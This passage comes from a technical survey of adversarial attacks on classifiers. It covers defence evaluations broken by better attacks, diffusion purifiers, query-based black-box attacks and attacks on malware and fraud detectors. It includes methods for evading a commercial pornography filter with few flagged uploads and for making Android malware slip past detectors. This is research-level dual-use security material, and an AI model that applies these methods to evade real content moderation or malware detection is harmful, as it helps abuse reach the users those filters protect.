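No single piece of advice applied to more than seven of the 13 defences, which supports the claim that no one strategy would have been enough.

A detector called The Odds are Odd shows how a simple change of objective can work. It adds noise to an input and rejects it if the logits shift in an unusual way. This catches both the overconfident answers that PGD produces and the borderline ones from smallest-change attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image xₜ from another class and had PGD copy its logits:

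minimise ‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

The new objective always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacks. When the objective was averaged over the noise with EOT, the detector caught none. The detector's designers had also tried EOT, but with the standard PGD objective, which still produced overconfident answers.

Another defence applied the function log(exp(y)) to its output. Mathematically this does nothing, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable. Removing the function was enough to break the defence.

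These cases suggest that extra parts help an attack when they remove a particular obstacle, as EOT did with the detector's noise, and that complexity alone does not make an attack succeed. A simple attack can still need a lot of computation. To break k-winners-take-all, a defence that makes the loss jump erratically, Tramèr and colleagues averaged 20,000 gradients around the current input at each of 100 steps, or two million gradients per image. The attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a claimed 50% to 0.16%. Each attack also required experts to read the defence's code and test several hypotheses, work that is hardly visible in the finished attack.

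### Signs that a search has failed

Besides the checks on ε and the number of steps, Athalye and colleagues list two warning signs that a search has failed. One is that a black-box attack beats a white-box one. The other is that random sampling of 100,000 or more points finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such advice into six automatic tests:

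| Problem | Test | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | The loss varies by an average of 10% or more at 100 random points very close to the input | EOT |
| Lost success | The search found an adversarial example but returned a different input | Return the best input found |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
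| Wrong model attacked | The input fools the simplified model used in the search, but not the real defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Stuck search | The attack fails even with no limit on ε | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues recommend first testing for missing gradients and unstable losses on about ten inputs, because either problem can make the full attack a waste of time. Versions of PGD in four popular software libraries also had an ordinary programming fault that lost successful attacks. They returned the last input they reached, even if only an earlier one was adversarial.

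The tests detected problems in the original evaluations of seven defences already known to be weak. The repairs had large effects, measured on 100 images per defence:

| Defence | Original evaluation | After repairs | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Use logits instead of softmax probabilities |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 9% | EOT and more steps |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 0% | EOT and more steps |
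| Group of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | 100 steps instead of 10 |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% | More steps, and a loss that avoids the rejection class |

Two of the tests still detected problems on k-winners-take-all after the repairs, so Pintor and colleagues expected that a better attack could lower the 9% further. They had averaged 2,000 samples, a tenth of the number Tramèr and colleagues used to reach almost zero.

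The choice of loss mattered here too. APGD reduced deep neural rejection's accuracy to 2% with cross-entropy, but only to 20% with DLR. This defence often gives all classes nearly the same score, which makes DLR's denominator extremely small.

Testers cannot tell from a warning how wrong a result is. Pintor and colleagues found that unlimited attacks failed on some inputs for all six published robust models they tested. They called those evaluations unreliable but did not establish how much lower the true figures were. A model that triggers no warnings may still not be robust, because the tests detect only known problems.

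### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

A 2024 defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere seemed to avoid these problems. It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, classifies them using features from several layers of one network, and combines the results with CrossMax. CrossMax rescales the scores and then takes the third-highest for each class, which limits the influence of any one layer.

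The defence had high accuracy under AutoAttack. When its designers changed a blank image so that the model would classify it as a cat, cat-like features appeared. Robust models often behave this way, so the gradients seemed meaningful and the model seemed robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking. They plotted the loss around an image and saw sharp spikes, but the loss became smoother when they fixed or averaged the defence's randomness. They also retrained the network's last layer so that every input had a nearby adversarial example. An adequate attack should find one in every test, but the attack from the original evaluation did so in only 60% of them.

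The researchers then built up their own attack in stages. This table gives robust accuracy on 100 images from each dataset, with ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search on a copy that uses an average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| EOT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More samples and the margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

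The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax during the search. The attack still had to fool the original defence but no longer had to follow its gradients. Attacks transferred from another model are often weak, but this one worked because the model used in the search was almost identical to the original.

The final version used up to 400 steps with 100 samples per step, or 40,000 gradients per image. Most of the benefit could be had with fewer gradients. APGD with 100 steps and 100 samples per step, also run on the copy without CrossMax, used 10,000 gradients and left robust accuracy at 16.4% on CIFAR-10 and 16.8% on CIFAR-100. Starting with a larger ε and then running 1,000 steps instead of 100 lowered these figures by only 2.6 and 0.9 percentage points.

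The first version of this evaluation ran several attacks in sequence but mistakenly measured each one's change from the previous output instead of the original image, so the total change could be ten times the limit. The defence's designer found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

### Purification by diffusion models

A diffusion model is a generative network that turns random noise into an image by removing a little noise at a time. A purification defence uses one to filter images before they reach an ordinary classifier. It adds noise to drown out any adversarial changes, then removes the noise in many small steps. An attacker therefore has to deal with both randomness and a long computation.

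DiffPure, one of the best-known purifiers, had a published robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. Its designers had approximated the gradient to save memory. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether the usual attacks, often designed for adversarially trained models, were the strongest against purifiers.

Du and colleagues compared BPDA with exact gradients on 510 CIFAR-10 images, using 100 PGD steps and 20 samples per step:

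| Purifier | Earlier result | BPDA | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 70.64% | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Purifier based on a discrete diffusion model | 54.69% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based purifier, 1,500 steps | 54.90% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

The energy-based purifier uses random sampling instead of a diffusion model to filter images. Du and colleagues retrained it with smoother activations, so its fall from 49.80% to 6.08% is the fairest measure of how much exact gradients help.

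*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes BPDA's poor performance here to the fact that diffusion purifiers alter the structure of even clean images, so the identity function approximates them poorly. It is a good approximation for JPEG compression and simple blurring, which leave an image almost unchanged. Replacing the identity function with a trained network does not necessarily help. *Keep It Real* (2025) used a trained network for BPDA against a diffusion purifier, and accuracy stayed at 69%. These failures cast doubt on other results that depend on BPDA. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 69.08% for a new purifier under 20 steps of BPDA, and an attack with exact gradients might lower that considerably.

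In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found several errors in the code of earlier attacks that were meant to use exact gradients. Some attacks averaged too few samples, and rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. With these problems fixed, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 48.05%, down from an earlier 62.11%, even though the corrected attack used only ten steps and previous attacks had used up to 100.

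The most serious error was in the evaluation of MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. The attack's gradient therefore has to pass through the guidance, which requires second derivatives that standard software does not compute by default. The original evaluation had no meaningful gradient and gave a robust accuracy of 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues restored the gradient through the guidance, and robust accuracy fell to 25.78%, based on the majority answer from 128 purifications.

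The result also depends on how the tester counts errors, because a randomised defence can classify the same image differently each time. Suppose each purification has an independent 10% chance of leading to a wrong answer. At least one of ten answers will be wrong 65% of the time, but a majority will be wrong only about 0.015% of the time. Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure both ways. Its robust accuracy was 17.19% when any error in ten purifications counted as a successful attack, and 39.45% under a majority vote. The lower figure is relevant if an attacker can keep resubmitting an image, and the higher one if the defender purifies each image several times and takes a vote.

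Miscounting a defence's errors can also make an attack look stronger than it is. *DiffAttack* (2023), an earlier attack on purifiers, reported a robust accuracy of 46.88% for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues ran the same attack and rechecked its images with 50 purifications each, robust accuracy was 61.57%. Some of the original successes were probably due to unlucky random draws during purification.

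The exact-gradient results are fairly consistent when testers average or vote over many purifications. Du and colleagues' 41.76% is close to Kassis and colleagues' 39.45%, although the two groups used different classifiers. *ADBM* (2024) also reports 45.83% for a version of DiffPure with full gradients and many samples.

Purifiers also provide a direct test of whether more complicated attacks are better. *DiffAttack* adds a loss at every denoising step. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging over all purifications gives poor directions, so their attack concentrates on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues gave both methods correct gradients and compared them with a standard attack. These are CIFAR-10 results, and GDMP is a second diffusion purifier:

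| Attack | DiffPure, any of ten wrong | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, any of ten wrong | GDMP, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| *DiffAttack* | 15.63% | 39.45% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| *DiffHammer* | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

Under a majority vote, *DiffHammer* beat the standard attack by only three images out of 256 on DiffPure and did much worse on GDMP. *DiffAttack* did slightly better than the standard attack on GDMP but 9.4 points worse in a test on ImageNet. Kassis and colleagues conclude that the additions are unnecessary. They also attribute the differences in the any-error results to random variation, but *DiffHammer*'s seven-point lead on DiffPure amounts to 18 images and may be real. Correct gradients made a larger difference, lowering the standard attack's any-error result on DiffPure from 36.91% to 17.19%.

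Much of the remaining robustness seems to come from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested an attacker who knows the random choices in advance and found that the purifiers could not remove the adversarial changes. Kassis and colleagues attacked without this knowledge by changing groups of neighbouring pixels together, because noise hides such smooth changes less easily. This lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 3.13% or less, even with a majority vote. That figure isn't comparable with the others, because the attack limits a measure of visible difference instead of ε. *TARO* (2026) used the same method to reduce the accuracy of two standard purifiers to zero, but reports that its new purifier resisted the attack better.

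These tests take far more computation than an ordinary attack. An attack with 100 steps and 20 samples per step needs 2,000 gradients per image, each computed through the whole purifier. For the energy-based purifier, that means three million sampling steps in the forward passes and another three million when the attack recomputes them. Du and colleagues report that such attacks can take several days. In *Keep It Real*, a successful attack on a diffusion purifier took two days on two A100 graphics processors.

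Recent evaluations of purifiers use fitted attacks. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 PGD steps with 20 samples per step, because AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on web-shop pages with nearly exact gradients and checks whether the search has finished. On 20 pages, running the attack for longer lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15. With ε = 128/255, which is enough to turn any page a uniform grey, the two purifiers were still 30% and 35% accurate. That test covered only ten pages, but accuracies so far above zero suggest that even this attack missed some adversarial examples.

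## Attacks that see only the model's answers

An attacker who cannot see a model's parameters has to work from its answers. Some services return a score for every class, which a score-based attack uses to check whether a small change helped. Others return only the chosen class, so a decision-based attack has to search near the decision boundary, where small changes alter the answer. A transfer attack builds the adversarial example on a substitute model and then submits it to the target.

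### Estimating a gradient from scores

The method of finite differences measures a gradient one feature at a time. It raises feature i by a small amount δ and divides the change in the loss by δ:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + δeᵢ) − L(x)) / δ

Here eᵢ is a change of 1 in feature i and 0 in all others. For the linear model with weights (2, −3, 1), an attacker using δ = 0.01 queries the original input and three altered ones, and gets scores of 0.50, 0.52, 0.47 and 0.51. Subtracting 0.50 from the last three and dividing by 0.01 gives the weights. This takes four queries for three features, or d + 1 queries for d features.

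Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 features, so estimating one gradient takes 268,204 queries (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018, *Prior Convictions*). Ten steps of PGD would take about 2.7 million. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimated gradients one coordinate at a time and reduced the number of dimensions to save queries, but according to Ilyas and colleagues, it still took hundreds of thousands of queries to attack an ImageNet classifier.

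A rough estimate of the gradient is often enough for an attack to succeed. Ilyas and colleagues took a single FGSM step with ε = 0.05, using the correct sign for a random 20% of the features and a random sign for the rest. About 60% of the signs were therefore correct, and the step fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) gets a rough gradient by changing all features at once along random directions, a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). In its simplest form, the estimate from k random directions u₁ to uₖ is:

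g = (1/k) Σᵢ uᵢ · (L(x + δuᵢ) − L(x)) / δ

The gradient estimate gives positive weight to directions that raise the loss and negative weight to directions that lower it. With k directions and d features, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(k/d) when k is much smaller than d. For 100 directions and 268,203 features, the cosine is only about 0.02.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that NES is close to the best possible method for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient. Reducing the number of queries further therefore requires such knowledge. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so an attacker can change blocks of pixels together. If the gradient were constant within blocks of 13 × 13 pixels, the image would have 23 × 23 × 3 = 1,587 unknown values. Finite differences would take 1,588 queries, and 100 random directions would give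 an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.25. The gradient also changes little from one step to the next, with a typical cosine of 0.9 between the two gradients, so the previous estimate is a good starting point.

Ilyas and colleagues built both ideas into an attack called Bandits and tested it on Inception v3 in ℓ∞, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image:

| Method | Failure rate | Average queries, all its successes | Average queries, images NES broke |
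|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, reusing earlier gradients | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, also using blocks | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

The first version of Bandits looks slower than NES in the middle column only because it also succeeded on harder images. Averages over successes can mislead when attacks fail at different rates.

### Square Attack step by step

Random search needs no gradient estimate at all. It tries a random change and keeps it if the score improves. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, made this efficient by choosing the shape of the changes carefully. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the ℓ∞ version works as follows:

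1. It covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within each stripe, it raises or lowers each colour channel by ε at random.
2. It picks a square at a random position. The first squares cover 5% of the image.
3. In each colour channel, it sets the whole square to either ε above or ε below the original values.
4. It queries the model, and keeps the new square if the margin has fallen. Otherwise, it undoes the change.
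5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the model gives a wrong answer or the budget runs out. The area of the squares halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations.

On a 224 × 224 pixel image, the side of the square shrinks from 50 pixels to 3. Like APGD, the attack makes large changes early and small ones later. Except in pixels already close to black or white, every value stays at the edge of its allowed range, where successful ℓ∞ changes usually lie.

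Squares work well because many image networks apply small square filters across the picture. Suppose the filter covers 3 × 3 pixels and the attacker changes 36 pixels. A 6 × 6 square contains the whole filter in 16 positions, a 3 × 12 rectangle in ten and a 2 × 18 rectangle in none. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, with ε = 0.05:

| Pixels changed | Direction of change | Average queries | Median queries |
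|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Random for each pixel | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | Same within each colour channel | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Random for each pixel | 153 | 15 |
| Square | Same within each colour channel | 73 | 11 |

All four versions started with stripes and succeeded on every image. Starting the last one from random noise instead raised the average to 91 and the median to 26.

Under the same conditions, Bandits took 727 queries on average and SignHunter, the closest competitor, took 129. On Inception v3, the averages were 957 for Bandits, 471 for SignHunter and 197 for Square Attack. On a third network, VGG-16, Square Attack had a median of one query, so the stripes alone were enough in at least half of its successful attacks.

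Square Attack, the last attack in AutoAttack, doesn't use gradients, so it can also expose gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues took a network that had been trained on handwritten digits to resist ℓ∞ attacks and tested it with ℓ2 perturbations of at most ε = 2. PGD with 100 restarts left robust accuracy at 59.8%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%.

### Walking along the decision boundary

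Without scores, an attacker who starts at the original image gets the same label for almost every small change. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, solved this by starting from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise. Their Boundary Attack then moves towards the original image in small steps:

1. It takes a random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original.
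2. If the model is still wrong, it takes a small step towards the original.
3. It keeps the new image if the model is still wrong, and otherwise goes back.

The attack adjusts the size of its sideways steps so that about half of them stay on the wrong side of the boundary. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too sharply for steps of that size. With enough queries, the attack found smaller ℓ2 changes on ResNet-50 than Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack did, but larger ones than DeepFool, another gradient attack, did.

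The Boundary Attack discards every failed step, although a failure also gives information about where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both kinds of answer to estimate which way the boundary faces. Each iteration of their attack, HopSkipJump, has three parts:

1. **Find the boundary.** The attack searches the line between the current adversarial example and the original, halving the interval until it is very close to the boundary.
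2. **Estimate a direction.** It queries B points at a small distance δ from the current one, in random directions u₁ to u_B. The estimate is v = (1/B) Σ φᵢuᵢ, where φᵢ is +1 if the model is wrong at that point and −1 if it is right.
3. **Take a step.** It moves along v, halving the step until the new point is adversarial.

Far from the boundary, all the φᵢ would be the same and v would be mostly noise. The attack subtracts their average from each φᵢ, which reduces the noise when the current point is slightly off the boundary. It starts with 100 random directions and increases the number in proportion to the square root of the iteration number.

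A model with two features shows why this works. The original input is (0, 0), and the model is wrong when x₁ + 2x₂ is greater than 2. The attack starts at (4, 0) and searches back towards the original until it reaches the boundary at (2, 0), a distance of 2. If it estimates the direction correctly, it then moves along (1, 2). This first step is as long as its current distance from the original and takes it to about (2.89, 1.79). Another search towards the original ends at (0.89, 0.55), a distance of 1.05. After one more iteration the distance is 0.94, close to the minimum of 0.89.

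Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and OPT, an attack that measures the distance to the boundary along many random directions. These are the median ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet images:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
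| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

HopSkipJump found adversarial examples closer to the original input with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. Targeted attacks were much harder. After 20,000 queries, the median distance for targeted HopSkipJump was still 10.95.

### Progress in queries per success

The original Boundary Attack took more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, according to Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. They ran it and several later attacks on ResNet-50 with 500 ImageNet images, and counted the queries each needed to reach a fixed median distance:

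| Attack | Target distance | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT (2018) | ℓ2 = 10 | 9,731 |
| Boundary Attack (2017) | ℓ2 = 10 | 4,555 |
| Sign-OPT (2019) | ℓ2 = 10 | 2,873 |
| HopSkipJump (2019) | ℓ2 = 10 | 1,752 |
| HopSkipJump (2019) | ℓ∞ = 8/255 | 3,591 |
| RayS (2020) | ℓ∞ = 8/255 | 328 |

An ℓ2 distance of 10 is a loose target, which helps explain why the Boundary Attack took only 4,555 queries here. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, changes each value by about 6.6 on a scale of 0 to 255.

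RayS, the fastest attack in ℓ∞, does not estimate a gradient. It moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, then reverses the direction within a rectangular block. One query shows whether the new pattern fools the model at the current distance. RayS uses more queries to find the new, shorter distance only if the pattern passes this test. The method is greedy and fails to find very small changes, so HopSkipJump does better when many queries are allowed.

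Later attacks also save queries by searching more selectively. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions at an approximate boundary distance, so it doesn't need to find the exact boundary for each. CGBA (2023) searches along a circular arc instead of a straight line. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) ran CGBA and HopSkipJump on an ImageNet model with a budget of roughly 6,700 queries each. CGBA reached a median ℓ2 distance of 1.21, compared with 2.24 for HopSkipJump.

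Work on decision-based attacks continued in 2026. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) runs CGBA's search on a compressed version of the image, and *GuidedRay* (2026) looks for better directions in targeted attacks. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) calls RayS a standard benchmark and tests it alongside ADBA and SurFree, an ℓ2 attack that treats the boundary as flat.

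Access to scores still greatly reduces the number of queries an attack needs. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries, while decision-based ones need thousands. The gap can be smaller in ℓ∞, as RayS's 328 queries show. Query counts also depend on how the attack changes the image. The score-based attack in *STROKE* (2026) needs a few thousand queries, but it covers about 1% or 2% of the image instead of changing every pixel slightly, so its count is not comparable with those at 8/255.

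### Building the example on a substitute

A transfer attack can use any white-box method, because the attacker has full access to the substitute. It works because models trained for the same task often make the same mistakes. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out that success depends partly on luck when the substitute is trained on separate data. Success is more likely if the attacker queries the target and trains the substitute to copy its answers, because this makes the two models' decision boundaries more alike.

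*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports an attack of this kind on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Using a substitute trained with 800 queries to the target, it achieved misclassification rates of 96.19% on Amazon's and 88.94% on Google's. The attacker could then reuse the substitute for any number of images, whereas a direct search at 328 queries per image would pass 800 queries on the third image. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) likewise notes that a substitute takes a lot of initial work but then produces each example quickly, so direct search may be better when the attacker needs only a few.

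These success rates do not carry over to every task. Brendel and colleagues noted in 2017 that copying a model through synthetic queries worked when images within a class looked alike, as with handwritten digits, but that nobody had shown it to work on CIFAR or ImageNet. Transfer can also fail because the example crosses the substitute's decision boundary but not the target's. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) describes a simplified test in which a transfer attack fooled the target in 29 of 100 cases.

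Attackers can raise the success rate by building the example on several substitutes at once. They can also use a substitute's gradient to choose directions for a decision-based attack. Chen and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the number of queries one version of the Boundary Attack needed, although it works only if the substitute and the target model are similar enough.

### When some queries cost more than others

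Counting queries makes sense if the attacker pays the same fee for each one. A content filter is different. Uploading a harmless picture costs almost nothing, but a picture that the filter flags as pornographic can get the account suspended. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore measure the cost of an attack as:

cost = Q(total) · c₀ + Q(flagged) · c(flagged)

Here c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c(flagged) is the extra cost when the filter classifies the input as bad. In the ImageNet comparison, a query counted as flagged whenever the model still gave the original class. At least half of the queries were flagged for every attack tested, including 74% for RayS and 84% for the Boundary Attack.

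Much of this cost comes from locating the boundary. Suppose it could lie at any of 10,000 positions between an adversarial example and the original image. The attacker can search in three ways:

| Search | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the interval each time | about 14 | about 7 |
| Start at the adversarial end and move one position at a time | up to 10,000 | 1 |
| Move 100 positions at a time, then search the last 100 one by one | up to 200 | 2 |

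The slower searches resemble the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible. They don't help with HopSkipJump's direction estimates, which use random points, about half of which fall on the flagged side. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced these estimates with OPT's, which rely on distances that the slower searches can measure.

The next table applies their published ratios to the earlier query counts, for the same distances of 10 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞:

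| Attack | Norm | Flagged queries | Other queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 | 4,975 | 4,756 |
| OPT, one position at a time | ℓ2 | 686 | about 1.7 million |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 | 953 | 799 |
| HopSkipJump with OPT's estimates, one position at a time | ℓ2 | about 610 | about 1.1 million |
| RayS | ℓ∞ | 244 | 84 |
| RayS, one position at a time | ℓ∞ | 103 | about 290 |
| RayS, two-stage search | ℓ∞ | about 140 | about 80 |

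Both modified versions of RayS also stop a search early once the distance has clearly improved.

OPT uses the most queries in total, but its modified version has fewer flagged queries than ordinary HopSkipJump. By these figures, the modified HopSkipJump is cheaper than the original only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate the real ratio at 1,000 to 10,000, based on the published rules of Facebook and X, so the change may or may not save the attacker money. The two-stage version of RayS is an easier choice because it uses fewer queries of both kinds than the original.

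Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial detector of pornographic images, using 200 pictures. RayS needed 225 queries to reach a median ℓ∞ distance of 32/255, and 172 of them were flagged. The version of RayS that moves one position at a time needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. If a platform restricted accounts after seven violations, as Meta does, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. These account numbers are hypothetical because the detector did not penalise flagged queries. The changes to the images were visible, partly because the service accepted only whole-number pixel values, which limits how finely an attack can search.

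Other kinds of attack differ in how many flagged queries they need. Score-based attacks usually start from the original image, so nearly all their queries are flagged until they succeed. A substitute model trained on separate data needs no queries to the target during the search, but one trained to copy the target's answers needs flagged examples for training.

Minimizing flags without regard to the total number of queries can also be a mistake. Salmani and colleagues give the example of a platform that allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends an account after ten violations. The modified HopSkipJump makes about a million harmless queries for every 100 flagged ones. The flagged queries would use up ten accounts, but the harmless ones would use up about 400 if the attacker opened a new account at each daily limit.

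Their own method takes as input the ratio of a flagged query's cost to an ordinary query's cost. If the ratio is nine, the boundary search tests a point one tenth of the way from the adversarial end instead of halfway. At a ratio of 1,000, a search that halves the interval has about 2.5 times the total cost of this one. To estimate a direction, the method samples around a point slightly inside the adversarial region so that fewer queries are flagged, and it gives each flagged answer more weight.

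Salmani and colleagues added these changes to four attacks. The table gives median ℓ2 distances on one ImageNet model, with a total budget of 10,000 cost units at a ratio of 2 and 250,000 at a ratio of 1,000:

| Attack | Ratio 2, original | Ratio 2, modified | Ratio 1,000, original | Ratio 1,000, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 4.09 | 3.45 | 17.49 | 7.59 |
| HopSkipJump | 2.24 | 2.13 | 23.72 | 12.28 |
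| GeoDA | 2.80 | 2.93 | 10.80 | 5.78 |
| CGBA | 1.21 | 1.15 | 9.97 | 6.23 |

At a ratio of 2, the changes make little difference, and CGBA is clearly the best attack. At 1,000, they reduce the distance by 38% to 57%, and modified GeoDA is slightly better than modified CGBA. HopSkipJump does better than SurFree at the lower ratio but worse at the higher one, where the budget allows only about 500 queries if half of them are flagged.

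## Malware, fraud and other inputs that must still work

An attack on a program or a loan record has to fool the model and also keep the input valid. A photograph is still a valid image after an attacker changes any of its pixels, but a program may stop running if the wrong byte is changed. Similarly, a lender's software can reject a record with contradictory fields before it reaches the model.

### Why image methods do not carry over

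A loan record includes the amount, the monthly interest rate r, the number of months n and the monthly instalment. The first three determine the fourth:

instalment = amount × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

A loan of 12,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of 398.57. PGD treats these four fields as independent. If it lowers the amount to 11,000 and leaves the instalment unchanged, the record is inconsistent, because the instalment should be 365.36. The model may well misclassify this record, but no real loan could produce it.

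*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for fraud and credit-risk models, describes further rules of this kind. A transaction amount must be positive, and a category must be one that exists. An attacker can misstate her own details on an application but can't edit credit bureau records or the platform's internal risk scores.

The perturbation size ε is a poor guide here too, as *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out for malware. A program may still work with a thousand extra bytes, but changing a single byte can break it.

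Many detectors also classify a program from a list of its features, such as the permissions it requests. A gradient attack can find a list that would fool the detector, but the attacker then needs a working program with exactly those features, and there may be none.

### Allowed changes and their side effects

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out a general framework for such attacks. They call the real objects, such as programs, the problem space, and the lists of numbers that the model reads the feature space. A function φ turns an object z into its features x = φ(z). For software, φ usually has no inverse and no derivative, so an attacker cannot follow the gradient back to the program. She has to apply a sequence of changes T to the object itself, within four constraints:

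- **Available transformations.** These are the changes the attacker can make automatically. For example, she may be able to add code but not remove it.
- **Preserved semantics.** The altered object must still do what the attacker needs. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this as passing the same set of tests.
- **Plausibility.** The object must look genuine to a person who inspects it. Checking this often takes human judges.
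- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive any steps that come before the model, such as the removal of unused code.

Changes that satisfy these constraints often alter features that the attacker did not mean to touch. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as η:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Here δ is the change the attacker wanted. Suppose a linear detector gives an app a score of 0.5, and a positive score means malware. The attacker adds a component that lowers the score by 0.8, which should bring it to −0.3. But the component needs supporting code to work, and that code has two features that raise the score by 0.2 and 0.3. The final score is 0.2, so the detector still catches the app. In the loan example, the corrected instalment is a side effect of lowering the amount.

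Side effects can also help the attacker, but she usually cannot calculate them in advance, because the same code may produce different side effects in different programs.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on real objects can exist only if some permitted change to the features fools the model. They also prove that an attack is certain to exist if that condition holds and the attacker can produce every permitted change to the features with a valid change to the object. Images meet the second condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately, but software generally does not.

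A proof that no permitted change to the features can fool a detector also covers real programs, as long as the permitted changes include everything an attacker can do. However, a successful attack on the features alone does not show that a working program could evade the detector.

To find an adversarial example that still works, an attacker can start from random changes and learn which ones help, or use the gradient to choose features and then look for changes that produce them. Pierazzi and colleagues tested an attack that adds working code from harmless apps to Android malware. It only adds code, to avoid disturbing the malicious functions. Using 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, they attacked DREBIN, a linear detector, and a hardened version that spreads its weights over more features. The attack evaded both detectors and took a few minutes per app on average. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude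 that criminals could offer adversarial malware as a service.

### A cheap attack first, then an expensive one

Tables of data are easier to handle than programs, because a tester can often write down the rules as formulas. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses four types of rule: which features the attacker cannot change, the upper and lower limits of each feature, the type of each feature (such as whole number or category), and the relationships between features. Its attack, CAA, combines a gradient method with an evolutionary search.

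The gradient method, CAPGD, adapts APGD to such rules. It maximises the following loss:

L′(x) = L(x) − Σᵢ penalty(x, ωᵢ)

L is the usual classification loss, and each ωᵢ is one rule. The penalty is zero if the record obeys the rule and otherwise measures how far the record is from obeying it. For example, a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts, so the penalty for breaking that rule could be the number of open accounts minus the total.

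CAPGD also repairs the record after each step by recalculating any feature that an equation determines, such as the instalment. It adjusts its step size as APGD does, and runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby.

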